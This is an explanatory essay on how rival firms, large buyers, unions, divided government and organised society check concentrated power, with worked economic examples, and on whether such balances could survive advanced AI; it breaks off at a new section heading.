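# Counterweights between powerful institutions, and the case for distributed power over advanced AI

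## The argument and its terms

In political and economic thought, a counterweight is an independent actor that can notice when another actor abuses its power and impose consequences for the abuse. Examples include a rival firm that wins over cheated customers, a court that strikes down an unlawful decree, and a union that can stop a factory. The idea belongs to an old argument that firms, markets and states solve problems no individual could, but stay useful to people only while other powers can check them. The danger is a concentration of power, in which a few actors can decide important matters and nobody else can stop them.

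Writers on artificial intelligence have taken up the argument because advanced AI could give a few people unusual power. They have in mind AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most intellectual work) and superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them). A government or company with such systems might need fewer workers, soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate. Opponents reply that control by one careful project could be safer than control by many, since each additional holder of a dangerous technology might misuse it or cut corners to keep up.

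### Collective intelligence

Collective intelligence is the problem-solving ability of a group, firm, market or state as a whole. The term describes performance and does not imply a group mind. In its survey *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, lists several ways a group can outdo its members. Ten therapists see ten times as many patients as one. A hospital treats illnesses that no one on its staff could treat alone, because the staff have specialised. Members also catch one another's errors, and when a crowd estimates a quantity, random mistakes tend to cancel in the average.

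The experiments behind this are old and small. In 1932 Shaw gave reasoning puzzles to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups solved them much more often. On the two problems that nobody solved, most of the suggestions that groups rejected were wrong, and the person who rejected a suggestion was usually not the one who had made it. Gordon found in 1924 that the average of many people's guesses at an object's weight was more accurate than the individual guesses, and that larger groups did better. But Taylor and Faust, using games of twenty questions in 1952, found no advantage for groups of four over pairs, and Thorndike's groups of 1938 beat individuals at every task except composing crosswords. AI Impacts describes its survey of these experiments as incomplete. It includes no measurements of firms or states, so extending the results from groups of four to a company of forty thousand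 relies on reasoning about specialisation and coordination.

Markets coordinate people who never meet. Allison Duettmann of the Foresight Institute, a technology think tank, gives the example of Alice, who has a cow to offer, Bob, who has fruit, and Carole, who has grain. Without money, Bob must arrange a three-way deal in which Alice's cow ends up with Carole. With money, each pair can trade separately without anyone knowing the whole plan, and the price of the cow summarises what buyers would gain from it and what it costs the seller to supply. Duettmann (2025), in *2. Skim the Manual*, places markets between natural language, which millions of speakers renegotiate with no one in charge, and government, which decides centrally. Large corporations also fall in between, because each has a command structure inside but has to deal with others that it does not command. Duettmann proposes to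 judge a whole civilisation's intelligence by how well it solves problems with the resources provided for them.

### Bostrom's three kinds of superintelligence

A firm that outperforms any person is not necessarily a superintelligence as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined the word in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished three kinds. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do tasks that other animals cannot, according to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5*. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and its performance across many general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system", according to *Collective superintelligence*, a reference entry on the Effective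 Altruism Forum.

No existing firm can meet that definition, because it would have to outperform existing systems, which include firms. Firms have the same kind of ability at a lower level. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI risk, describes corporations as strong examples of collective intelligence for work that can be split into many person-sized tasks and done in parallel, such as designing every part of a smartphone or selling coffee in thousands of shops at once. Some work can't be split this way, so no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent Einstein's theory of general relativity. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against a worldwide team that voted on its moves over the internet.

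Organisations are also slower than the people in them. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react at once, but no faster than any other person would. The company's own intelligence went into hiring, training and placing that employee, which may have taken months or years.

A reader commenting on the AI Impacts survey goes further and denies that corporations are superintelligent in any useful sense. The reader's test is whether an outsider can spot a better way for the corporation to reach its own goals. Outsiders often can, since share prices commonly jump when a company corrects a mistake that much of the market had recognised for years. Someone replying to the comment accepts this but makes a narrower claim, which is enough for the argument about counterweights, that corporations and states are still powerful, partly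 autonomous agents that people have tried to constrain in advance, and that the record of those attempts is worth having.

It is less clear how far the record applies to AI. The checks people know how to build have worked on organisations that are slow and full of people who can object, leak or leave. Experience with corporations covers only the power of large numbers, while AISafety.info points out that a future AI system might combine large numbers with exceptional thought and high speed.

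### Civilisation as an aligned superintelligence

Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Duettmann use the word "superintelligence" more loosely than Bostrom. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* and their book *Gaming the Future*, they claim that civilisation as a whole is already a superintelligence, and in the book they add that it is aligned with human interests. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the standard of comparison. They compare civilisation with an individual, whom it plainly outperforms, while Bostrom's standard is the best system now in existence. The economist Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research also uses the word in the looser sense. In a talk covered in the Harvard Gazette article *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counted corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences that have existed for thousands of years.

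"Aligned" has an unusual meaning here. In AI research, an aligned system is roughly one that pursues the goals its designers or users intend. Peterson and colleagues say that civilisation has no goals, only what they call a tropism, a tendency to grow in certain directions as a plant grows toward light. They call the direction "Pareto-preferred". Duettmann (2024), in *Gaming the Future*, defines a change as Pareto-preferred if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The argument is that people tend to agree only to what they expect to benefit from, so an exchange that both sides were free to refuse probably benefits both. The more a civilisation runs on such exchanges, therefore, the more it drifts toward outcomes that help some and harm none. Alignment in this sense is a property of the process and doesn't require anyone to specify what is good for humanity.

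The reasoning has gaps, some of which the three authors acknowledge. A deal between two parties can hurt a third, as when a factory and its customers agree on a price but the smoke harms the neighbours. People also consent to things that are bad for them. And voluntary exchange does little for those who have nothing to offer and no power to refuse. Orangutans, for example, have gained nothing from millennia of growth in human commerce. Peterson and colleagues write that civilisation follows Pareto-preferred paths only "imperfectly", and they take seriously the possibility that human skills will have little or no economic value once AGI fully surpasses people. They suggest handing out tradeable rights to unclaimed resources in space, so that people would own something when they could no longer sell their work.

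Duettmann cites a long decline in violence and improvements in health and education as evidence. These trends are consistent with the claim, but they do not show that voluntary exchange was the cause, since medicine, compulsory schooling and strong states also developed over the same centuries.

The claim about civilisation leaves open how its parts behave. A whole can serve people tolerably well while some of its largest members would exploit them if they could. Peterson and colleagues themselves call corporations and nation states "existing superintelligences", in a passage about who carries out cyber attacks. On this account, the freedom to say no is what protects people from exploitation, but it gives little protection to someone who faces a single employer, seller or ruler. Duettmann likewise concludes that a single dominant actor can override other people's refusals without fear of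 a response.

### The argument, step by step

The full argument has six steps, and different evidence bears on each.

1. *Large organisations produce benefits that individuals cannot.* Shaw's and Gordon's experiments support this for small groups. Research on how one dominant voice can spoil a group's judgement shows a condition under which it stops being true.
2. *The aims of these organisations diverge from other people's.* An organisation's aim, here, is the result toward which its rules and rewards push the people inside it, such as profit, votes or territory. The behaviour of AI developers under commercial pressure is the most relevant recent test.
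3. *Size lets them act on the divergence.* Two forces matter. Economies of scale exist where doubling an actor's resources more than doubles its output, and they help the largest actor pull away. Diffusion, the spread of knowledge, skill and control from leading actors to others, lets the rest catch up. Figures on who holds the chips, the models and the customers indicate which force is winning in AI.
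4. *Counterweights make such conduct costly.* The economist John Kenneth Galbraith looked for them in large buyers and unions, and James Madison in a divided government. The evidence is the record of markets, courts, auditors and organised citizens, including the cases where they failed.
5. *So a balance among large organisations keeps most of the benefits and limits the harm.* Comparisons between one leading AI project and several competing ones bear most directly on this, because competition can also push developers to take risks.
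6. *Advanced AI may upset the balance.* This depends on how far rulers and owners still need the cooperation of many people, and on whether wide access to AI, or AI systems that check one another as David Brin and Eric Drexler have proposed, could make up for the loss.

The inference that balance keeps the benefits and limits the harm needs two assumptions beyond the earlier steps. The first is that the checks do less harm than the abuse they prevent. A drug regulator that delays every medicine by ten years restrains careless manufacturers, but it may do more harm than it prevents. The second is that powers which restrain each other also protect everyone else, which may be false. Nuclear-armed states have deterred attacks on themselves for decades while wars went on in countries without such weapons. Two superpowers, or two superintelligent systems, could deter each other and still tacitly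 agree that a third party is not worth a fight.

How counterweights respond also matters. Duettmann distinguishes a "robust" arrangement, in which several powers keep each other in check by watching, from an "antifragile" one, in which they join forces to push back whichever power is growing dangerous. Her example of the second is the Peace of Westphalia of 1648, which obliged guarantor powers to defend the constitution of the Holy Roman Empire when an injured party called on them. The second arrangement is harder on its members, since each has to make sacrifices now to prevent a danger that may fall on someone else.

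### Balance within and between kinds of institution

Power can be balanced within one kind of institution, as when firms check other firms or governments check other governments. It can also be balanced between kinds, as when a state restrains firms by law and firms restrain a state by moving their money or suing the government. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, pictures balance between kinds as a triangle of government, business and mass movements. Each has a means of power that the others lack. Governments command police and armies, businesses command capital and technical skill, and mass movements have numbers and can withhold work, votes or obedience. Each can also do harm on its own, including mass movements, since a crowd can persecute a minority without help from the state.

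One sort of balance can exist without the other. A country may have hundreds of competing firms and a ruling party that nobody can vote out. Competing firms share some interests, such as weak regulation, and on those points their rivalry protects no one. Strengthening one sort of balance can also weaken the other. A government that breaks up its largest company restores competition among firms, but it may also remove the one company able to resist it. A particular concern in AI is that a state could take over a leading developer, or come to depend on it, so that those who make the law and those who control the technology no longer check each other.

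Political theorists also distinguish "power to" from "power over". "Power to" is the ability to bring things about, such as curing a disease or laying a railway. "Power over" is the ability to make other people do or accept what they would otherwise refuse. Defenders of balance want to limit "power over" while keeping "power to", which is how large organisations produce their benefits. The two are hard to separate in practice, because the sole maker of a cure has power over everyone who is ill. But growth affects them differently. If every actor's resources double, each can do more, but their power over one another need not change. "Power over" depends on an actor's size relative to the rest and on what alternatives people have, which is why the argument is about each actor's share of resources.

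### The concentration index

Economists summarise shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or concentration index, which is the sum of the squares of each actor's share of the total. If one actor holds everything, the index is 1. If *n* actors hold equal shares, each contributes (1/*n*)², so the index is 1/*n*. One divided by the index therefore gives an effective number of equal actors.

Suppose four companies hold 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent of a market. The index is 0.7² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.52. One divided by 0.52 is about 1.9, so the market is about as concentrated as one that two companies share equally. Competition authorities often square the percentages instead of the fractions, which turns 0.52 into 5,200.

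The index is a poor guide to whether anyone can resist the leader. Two companies with 50 per cent each score 0.50, almost the same as the four-company market, where the largest company is seven times the size of the next. If the three small companies merged, the index would rise to 0.58, which suggests a loss of balance, even though one competitor with 30 per cent may be a much better check on the leader than three with 10 per cent each. The result also depends on which shares are measured. A company may have a modest share of AI revenue but a very large share of the computing power needed to train the next generation of models.

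## Rivals, large buyers and unions as checks in markets

### Shared motive and size

Buterin gives two reasons why large firms do harm. One is that nearly all companies want profit, so where profit conflicts with the public interest, they tend to push in the same direction and their efforts add up. The other is size. A company can make money by serving customers better or by changing market conditions in its favour, for example by lobbying for a rule that keeps newcomers out. Growth makes the second method more rewarding, because a favourable rule is worth more to a company with more sales, and it also gives the company more money to spend on getting the rule.

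A made-up calculation shows how much size could matter. Suppose the effort a firm puts into bending its surroundings grows with the square of its size, because the gain and the means each grow in proportion to size. A firm worth $1 billion is 100 times as large as a firm worth $10 million, so it makes 10,000 times the effort. A hundred of the small firms are together worth as much as the big one, but they make only 100 times the effort of one small firm. The big firm therefore does 100 times as much bending as all of them combined. (On this assumption, total effort rises in step with the concentration index, since both are sums of squares.)

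The square is only an illustration, and the real relationship may be much weaker. Small firms can also pool their money in a trade association, although each is tempted to let the others pay because it would benefit from the new rule either way.

### Galbraith's countervailing power

Economists traditionally expected rivals to restrain firms. A textile mill that overcharged would lose its customers to another mill, and if all the mills raised their prices together, the high profits would attract new mills. In *American Capitalism* (1952), Galbraith argued that this restraint had faded in much of American industry. A few large firms dominated many markets, newcomers found it hard to enter, and by unspoken convention the existing firms did not undercut one another. Yet Americans did not seem as exploited as the theory implied. Galbraith explained this by arguing that the firms' customers and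 suppliers had also become strong, and he called their strength countervailing power.

In a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith*, Galbraith (2001) argued that power on one side of a market gives people on the other side a reason to organise in self-defence. It also offers them a reward, because they can take a share of a firm's monopoly profits. He therefore didn't think strong buyers and strong sellers faced each other by accident.

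Galbraith's main example was steel. At the turn of the twentieth century, a steel mill's customers could go elsewhere, but its workers usually could not. As late as the early 1920s they worked twelve hours a day and seventy-two hours a week, with a twenty-four-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed. Galbraith thought that the companies' power, more than any organiser's talent, created the steelworkers' union. He noted that the strongest American unions were generally in industries with strong corporations, such as cars, rubber and electrical goods. Farming had no significant union, because most farmers had little power over their workers and no monopoly profits to share. But in California, where the farms were large, workers kept trying to organise.

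This pattern fits the theory, but it also has other explanations. Large factories bring thousands of workers together, which makes organising easier. Steelworkers formed a lasting union only after Congress protected the right to organise in 1935, although steel companies had been powerful for decades. Countervailing power may therefore need help from the state to appear at all. Galbraith did not claim that his theory explained every union.

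Large retailers were Galbraith's other main example. Chains such as the grocer A&P and the department store Sears could get lower prices by threatening to make a product themselves or by offering all their business to one manufacturer. More often, they kept manufacturers unsure whether the next order would come. He argued that shoppers benefited because almost anyone could open a shop, so a chain that kept the savings for itself risked losing business to cheaper rivals.

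Galbraith also described where the mechanism failed. Thousands of small builders competed to build American houses, but each bought materials in small quantities from powerful suppliers, so their competition did little to make houses cheaper. Car makers and oil companies largely avoided strong retailers by controlling their own distribution. And in an inflationary boom, a seller with more orders than it can fill has no reason to make concessions to any one customer, even a large one. Almost fifty years later, Galbraith wrote that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

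### Two monopolies and one customer

The economist George Stigler objected in 1954 that Galbraith had not explained why a contest between strong buyers and strong sellers should "eliminate, and not merely redistribute, monopoly gains" (quoted in Loertscher and Marx, 2020, *Incomplete Information and IO*). For example, a manufacturer and a retailer might fight over who gets the profit while the shopper pays the same price as before.

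An example shows when Stigler is right. Suppose shoppers buy 100 − *P* units of a product at a price of *P* dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. The retailer's only cost is what it pays the supplier. If suppliers compete with one another, and retailers do too, the price falls to $20 and shoppers buy 80 units.

If one company both makes and sells the product, its profit is (*P* − 20)(100 − *P*), which is highest at a price of $60. It then sells 40 units and earns $1,600.

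If one company makes the product and another is the only retailer, the price goes up again. A retailer that pays a wholesale price of *W* earns (*P* − *W*)(100 − *P*), and does best by charging halfway between *W* and 100. The supplier anticipates this and sets *W* at $60. The retailer then charges $80 and sells only 20 units. Economists call this double marginalisation, because two firms each add a monopolist's mark-up to the same product. It also hurts the firms, whose combined profit falls to $1,200.

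If the retailer can bargain the wholesale price down to $20, it charges $60, and sales return to 40 units. The table compares these cases with two others in which retailers compete. A shopper's gain is the most they would have paid minus what they paid.

| Suppliers and retailers | Wholesale price | Retail price | Units sold | Firms' combined profit | Shoppers' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
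| Many suppliers, many retailers | $20 | $20 | 80 | $0 | $3,200 |
| One supplier, many retailers | $60 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $800 |
| One supplier, one retailer, supplier sets the wholesale price | $60 | $80 | 20 | $1,200 | $200 |
| One supplier, one retailer with all the bargaining power | $20 | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $800 |
| One supplier, many retailers that bargain together but compete for shoppers | $20 | $20 | 80 | $0 | $3,200 |

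Shoppers benefit from a retailer's power over its supplier but are hurt by its power over them. If the retailer is a monopoly, making it a tougher bargainer can bring the price down from $80 to $60. But if retailers compete and the supplier is the only monopoly, the price is already $60. Merging the retailers into one strong buyer would then leave shoppers no better off even if the buyer won every negotiation, and would raise the price to $80 if it lost. Shoppers get the full benefit only in the last row, where retailers buy as one but compete when selling.

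That combination is hard to sustain, because retailers that are allowed to negotiate together would also gain from raising their selling prices together. Alexander (2020), in *Countervailing Power*, a white paper for the American Antitrust Institute, argues that when monopolists face each other across a market, they are nearly certain to coordinate. A joint monopoly price gives them more to divide, and they can often reach it without any agreement that American law would forbid. In the example, they could trade at $20 wholesale, charge shoppers $60 and split the $1,600 profit through a fixed fee. Shoppers would pay less than the $80 they pay when each firm adds its own mark-up, but a change in bargaining strength would then affect only the size of the fee, as Stigler predicted.

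### Employers and unions

Workers usually differ in the lowest wage they will accept, whereas every unit in the pricing example costs the same to supply. Suppose a town has only one employer, and each worker brings in $40 an hour. One resident will work for $1 an hour, another for $2, another for $3, and so on. If many employers competed for these people, the wage would rise to $40 and 40 of them would work. The lone employer has to pay everyone the same wage, and does best by offering $20 and hiring 20 people. A 21st worker would bring in another $40 an hour but add $41 to the wage bill, because the employer would have to pay that worker $21 and give the other 20 a $1 raise.

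Economists call this kind of power monopsony. A union can undo some of its harm. If the union insists on $30 an hour, the employer can no longer lower the wage by hiring fewer people, so it hires all 30 who are willing to work at that wage, raising both pay and employment. But if the union insisted on more than $40, no worker would bring in enough to cover their wage, so the employer would hire no one. In a real firm, some jobs are worth more than others, so jobs would disappear gradually as the wage rose.

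A strong buyer therefore increases output in the pricing example and reduces it in this one. Hemphill and Rose, in *Mergers that Harm Sellers*, distinguish this classical monopsony power from bargaining leverage, which a buyer gains when a failed negotiation would hurt the seller more than the buyer. Leverage may simply move money from seller to buyer, but a monopsonist holds prices down by buying less.

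Demirer and Rubens (2025), in *Welfare Effects of Buyer and Seller Power*, combine the two cases in one model. They measure the buyer's bargaining power on a scale from 0 to 1 and find the level at which the buyer's and the seller's power offset each other. Below that level, the seller's mark-up reduces output and more buyer power helps, while above it the buyer holds output down and more seller power helps. The offsetting level is lower when the seller's costs rise steeply with output, because a strong buyer then gains more by buying less. It is higher when consumers keep buying as prices rise, because mark-ups then do more damage. In the pricing example, where costs are flat, the offsetting level is 1, so the retailer needs all the bargaining power.

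Demirer and Rubens applied the method to American construction workers, using existing estimates of labour supply and demand. If the workers formed a union, output would be highest when the employers' bargaining power was 0.42, which would make the union slightly stronger than the employers. For Chinese tobacco farmers the figure was 0.92, which suggests that a farmers' cooperative would probably bargain too hard and reduce output. Both calculations are about hypothetical organisations, so they don't show what actual unions or cooperatives have done. They also leave out effects on investment and innovation.

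A union can also be worth having even if it doesn't raise output. Alexander, who opposes most uses of countervailing power, points out that American law exempts unions and farm cooperatives from some competition rules because lawmakers wanted to protect the living standards of workers and family farmers. On that view, a union that moves $5 an hour from shareholders to steelworkers has achieved its purpose, even if steel gets no cheaper.

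### When equal bargaining power creates more trade

In his objection, Stigler treats bargaining as a way to divide a fixed amount of money. Simon Loertscher and Leslie Marx show that the amount can depend on who has the power, because people who bargain usually don't know each other's limits.

In their example, a buyer wants one item from one supplier. With the figures scaled to dollars, the item's value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100, and so is the supplier's cost. Each knows only their own figure. If the buyer has all the power, they make a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, and their best offer is half of what the item is worth to them. So a buyer who values the item at $80 offers $40. A supplier whose cost is $50 refuses, and the two lose a trade worth $30 to them together. The buyer accepts this risk because a low offer saves them money whenever the supplier's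 cost is low enough for them to accept.

When the buyer and supplier have equal power, each writes down a price, and they trade halfway between the two if the buyer's price is at least as high as the supplier's. The buyer still bids less than the purchase is worth to it, and the supplier still asks for more than its cost, but both do so by a smaller margin. In the same case, the buyer would write about $62 and the supplier about $58, and they would trade at $60.

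Averaged over all possible values and costs, the two sides together gain $12.50 when one side has all the power and about $14.06 when power is equal. If they traded whenever the item was worth more to the buyer than it cost the supplier, the average would be $16.67. Equal power recovers a little over a third of the gain lost when one side has all the power. But the side that gives up its power sees its own average gain fall from $8.33 to $7.03.

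Loertscher and Marx conclude from this that a merger between suppliers never increases the total gain if it leaves bargaining power unchanged. A merger can increase it by bringing the two sides closer to equality, which requires that the buyer was the stronger side before and keeps some power afterwards. If the buyer keeps none, one dominant party has replaced another. Even a merger that raises the total is bad for the buyer, who loses a competing supplier and then faces a tougher one. In their *Merger Review for Markets with Buyer Power*, a powerful buyer suffers less than a weak one when two similar suppliers merge, but is still worse off unless the merger cuts costs.

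Balance also helps in other recent models, but they define it differently. Choné, Linnemer and Vergé (2021), in *On double marginalization and vertical integration*, also assume private information and find that double marginalisation is worst when the buyer has all the bargaining power and disappears when the two sides' bargaining weights are balanced. Avignon, Chambolle and colleagues (2025), in *Markups, Markdowns, and Bargaining in a Vertical Supply Chain*, find that the outcome is best when each firm's bargaining power exactly offsets the other's market power. In their model and in Demirer and Rubens's, offsetting power need not be equal power, so two firms of similar size may be far from that balance.

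Results for two parties may not carry over to a whole economy. *Multilateral Market Power in Input-Output Networks* (2026) models networks in which firms can influence both the prices they pay and the prices they charge. If the network is symmetric enough, giving buyers power worsens the distortions from market power. A firm that knows it can influence the prices it pays sets larger margins than one that takes those prices as given, so adding a counterweight at every stage may be worse than having fewer.

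### What large buyers have achieved

Large buyers often pay less, though not always because they are powerful. A supplier may save money by delivering to one warehouse instead of fifty shops. *Countervailing Power* (Snyder, 2008) also describes several ways in which size improves a buyer's position. A large buyer can more credibly threaten to make the product itself. It can also break up collusion among suppliers, since each has more to gain by secretly undercutting the others for a large order than for a small one.

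Early studies compared supplier profits across industries and often found lower profits where buyers were concentrated. Industries differ in many other ways, so later researchers looked at buyers within a single industry. Ellison and Snyder studied wholesale pharmaceuticals, and Sorensen studied the discounts that Connecticut hospitals gave insurers. According to Snyder's summary, both found that larger buyers got discounts only where suppliers competed. If only one company makes a drug, even a big pharmacy chain can't switch to another supplier.

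Galbraith presented countervailing power as a replacement for competition, though he also noted that strong buyers could play sellers off against each other. The pharmaceutical and hospital results suggest that this tactic matters more than he acknowledged. Strong buyers seem to make good use of any remaining rivalry among suppliers, but they achieve much less where there is none.

Demirer and Rubens also studied coal sales to power plants in Texas from 2005 to 2014. They used cost and price data from the mines and plants to estimate how supply and demand responded to price, then calculated how much bargaining power on each side would explain the observed coal prices. The power companies had more bargaining power, averaging 0.75 on the scale from 0 to 1. For most pairs of companies, however, the buyer's power was still below the offsetting level, mainly because demand for electricity responded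 less to price than the supply of coal did. The mines' power caused 74.9 per cent of the lost output, and the plants' power caused the rest.

So making the stronger bargainer even stronger would usually have raised output, and it was not the main source of the problem. These figures depend on the bargaining model, since nobody can observe bargaining power directly. They also measure lost output against what the mines and plants would have produced by maximising their joint profit. In the pricing example, that would mean a price of $60, so even a perfect balance by this standard could leave consumers paying a monopoly price.

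Health insurance is the clearest case of a large buyer that gets a discount without passing it on. Alexander cites several American studies that found lower hospital prices where a few insurers dominated the market, though hospitals in those places may be cheaper for other reasons. But the economist Leemore Dafny, whom Alexander also cites, told a Senate committee in 2015 that mergers between insurers tended to lower payments to hospitals and doctors while premiums went up.

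The pricing example would lead us to expect this when buyers merge and face less competition for their own customers. Alexander reports that Dranove, Rothman and Toniatti reached a similar conclusion about mergers between intermediaries. They found that consumers pay less only if suppliers are highly concentrated, the intermediaries' own market is highly competitive and the merging firms are not close rivals. They thought few markets would meet all three conditions.

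The result could be different if patients themselves were the powerful buyer, because they would have no one further down the chain to overcharge. Alexander accepts this but doubts it happens often, since millions of consumers rarely act together. Her main exception is the federal government bargaining on their behalf.

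## Divided government and organised society

A government strong enough to bargain for millions of patients is also strong enough to jail them or take their property. People have tried to limit that danger by dividing government into parts that can check one another, and by organising outside it.

### Means and motives

In *The Federalist 51*, a defence of the proposed American constitution, Madison (1788) argued that external rules had proved inadequate to keep the powers of government separate in practice. He thought each branch needed the means to resist the others, and its officials needed personal reasons to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who wants to be important has a reason to defend the Senate's powers, whether or not he cares about liberty.

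Separation of powers requires each branch to be independent in its appointments and pay. If the legislature could cut a judge's salary, the judge would be independent only in name. Madison thought the people should ideally choose the members of every branch through separate channels. He made an exception for judges, because the job needs unusual qualifications and because people with permanent posts soon stop feeling dependent on whoever appointed them.

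In a republic the legislature tends to dominate, so Madison wanted to split it into two chambers, elected in different ways, and to strengthen the executive. But he doubted that an absolute veto was the right way to strengthen it, because the executive might lack the nerve to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. He suggested instead connecting the executive with the weaker chamber, so that the chamber would defend the executive's rights without giving up its own. The federal system added another layer, since the states and the national government would check each other and each would have its own internal checks.

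Madison worried about majorities as well as rulers. A hereditary king can protect a minority, but he may also side with the majority or turn on everyone. Madison preferred a large country with so many interests and religious sects that an unjust majority would be hard to form. He expected that Rhode Island, left to itself, would have so much oppression by majorities that even the factions responsible would soon want a power independent of the people.

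Checks between branches depend on officials identifying with their own branch. A legislator whose career depends on the president's party may have more reason to protect the president than the legislature. From 1929 to 1997, a single party controlled Mexico's presidency and both chambers of its congress, so officials in the two branches had little reason to resist one another, even though the branches were formally separate.

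### Avoiding the worst outcome

In *Gaming the Future*, Peterson and colleagues compare the American constitution to the principle of least privilege in computer security, which gives each program only the access it needs for its task. The constitution gave officials only the power their jobs required and set institutions at odds with one another. On this reading, the framers mainly wanted to avoid tyranny rather than design the best possible government, and they accepted a slower and less efficient government in return. Peterson and colleagues think that people planning for advanced AI should likewise concentrate on ruling out the worst cases.

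This is a sensible trade if the worst outcome is much worse than ordinary inefficiency and hard to reverse. But it favours whatever is already in place, which may be terrible. The constitution permitted slavery, and the checks it created later helped to preserve it. In 1847, the House of Representatives voted to ban slavery from any land acquired from Mexico, but the ban failed in the Senate. Enslaved people could not vote or hold office, so the ambitions of officials did little to protect them.

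Peterson and colleagues also point out that the constitution has lasted a long time and that most Americans live better than they used to. This is weak evidence for its design, since living standards have also risen in countries with very different constitutions.

### A contest between state and society

Madison regarded divided government as a backup to the main control on government, the people themselves. *Weak, Despotic, or Inclusive?*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson (2022), models how strong that control is likely to be. It treats a ruling elite and the rest of society as rivals who each invest in strength. The elite builds up the state's ability to raise taxes, enforce laws and carry out decisions. Society builds up its ability to act together, for example in elections, protests and strikes. Strength decays, so each side has to keep investing just to maintain it.

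The two sides then compete for the country's income. The elite wins all of it if the state's strength, *s*, is at least society's strength, *x*, plus a random number that represents luck. Otherwise society wins all of it.

Each side invests more when a little more strength would do more to improve its chances, and the improvement is largest in a close contest. Suppose that strength runs from 0 to 100 and luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points. Two equal sides each have a 50 per cent chance of winning, and 10 more points would raise either side's chance to about 66 per cent. But if the state is 60 points ahead, it already wins 99 per cent of the time, and another 10 points would add less than one percentage point. For society, 10 more points would raise the chance of winning only from about 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Neither side then has much reason to invest,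 because the state is already safe and society would probably lose anyway.

Acemoglu and Robinson also assume that strength is more expensive to build from a low level. A state can't collect much tax until it has trained, paid and stationed its collectors. Society therefore invests up to the point where

*h*(*x* − *s*) = *c*′(*i*) + max(0, *γ* − *x*).

The left side is how much a little more strength raises society's chance of winning, which is largest when *x* equals *s*. On the right, *c*′(*i*) is the ordinary cost of one more unit of investment when society is already investing *i*. The last term is the extra cost of investing when society's strength is below the threshold *γ*. The elite's condition is the same with *s* and *x* swapped.

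The long-run result depends on where the two sides start:

- If they start close together, both keep investing until they reach full strength. Acemoglu and Robinson call this an inclusive state.
- If the state starts far ahead, society's strength falls to zero and the state becomes despotic.
- If society starts far ahead, the state's strength falls to zero, or in their terms the state is weak.

A despotic state ends up weaker than an inclusive one because an elite with no serious rival stops investing before it reaches full strength.

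The despotic and weak outcomes depend on impatience. Acemoglu and Robinson show that if state and society both care enough about the future, both reach full strength from any starting point, even when one begins much stronger than the other. This is presumably because the weaker side is willing to invest for years before it has a real chance of winning.

The model also doesn't show that balance makes people better off. In its simplest version the country's income is fixed, so a close contest only makes both sides spend more on fighting over it. Balance benefits people if strong states and well-organised societies also make a country more productive, as Acemoglu and Robinson think they do. Because the model treats society as a single player, it leaves out the oppressive majorities that Madison feared.

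### Three countries

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the model by comparing Switzerland, Montenegro and Prussia. In 1291, men from three Swiss cantons swore to aid one another and to reject any judge who had bought his office or came from outside. The cantons also had assemblies that men could take part in directly. Their combined forces defeated the Habsburgs in 1315, and the continuing threat of war probably encouraged otherwise independent cantons to accept more central authority.

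Montenegro was often at war too, but its clans resisted attempts to build a state. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, several clans revolted and declared independence, and a member of one of those clans assassinated him in 1860. In Prussia, war helped the ruler overpower the assemblies that had limited him. On this account, the pressure of war can produce any of the model's outcomes, depending on how strong each side was beforehand.

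Acemoglu and Robinson estimate that in 1860 taxes came to about 10 per cent of national income in Switzerland and 5 per cent in Prussia, as the model would predict. But the Swiss figure is shaky, because central taxes were only about 1.8 per cent of income and most of the total is an estimate of cantonal and other local taxes. They could not find historical totals for the cantons, so they used the ratio of local to federal taxes in 1965 and 2018. They also chose the two countries because their states had turned out so differently, so the comparison illustrates the model but is not a strong test of it.

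### Democracy and growth

Studies of many countries provide a broader test, but they mostly measure economic growth, which is only loosely related to whether people are safe from their rulers. *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2019) used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, including 122 changes to democracy and 71 changes back.

Simply comparing incomes before and after such a change would be misleading, because dictatorships often collapse during recessions. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore adjusted for each country's income over the previous four years, its lasting differences from other countries and worldwide changes from year to year. In their preferred calculation, a country that became a democracy was about 17 per cent richer per person after 25 years than it would otherwise have been. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 27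 per cent, and other versions gave results between 9 and 30 per cent. The gains came slowly, and Acemoglu told MIT News that after five or six years the new democracies were not appreciably richer than non-democracies.

This method assumes that countries about to become democracies were not already heading for faster growth than others with similar recent incomes. That could be false if, for example, a peace settlement led to both elections and new investment. Democracy often spreads through a region in waves, and a country's neighbours may push it towards democracy for reasons unrelated to its own economic prospects. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore tried to avoid the problem by using only the changes that these waves predicted, and estimated a gain of about 25 per cent after 25 years.

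But waves of democratisation can bring other changes too. When communism collapsed in eastern Europe, countries gained elections, private ownership and access to western markets within a few years. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to separate the spread of democracy from regional economic shocks, but they count market reforms that follow democratisation as part of democracy's effect on growth. If those reforms would have happened anyway, democracy caused less of the growth than they estimate.

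Acemoglu and colleagues also can't separate the effect of checks on rulers, such as a strong court or legislature, from the effect of elections. Their measure of democracy combines free elections, limits on the executive and broad political participation, which tend to improve together.

### Autocracies with and without limits

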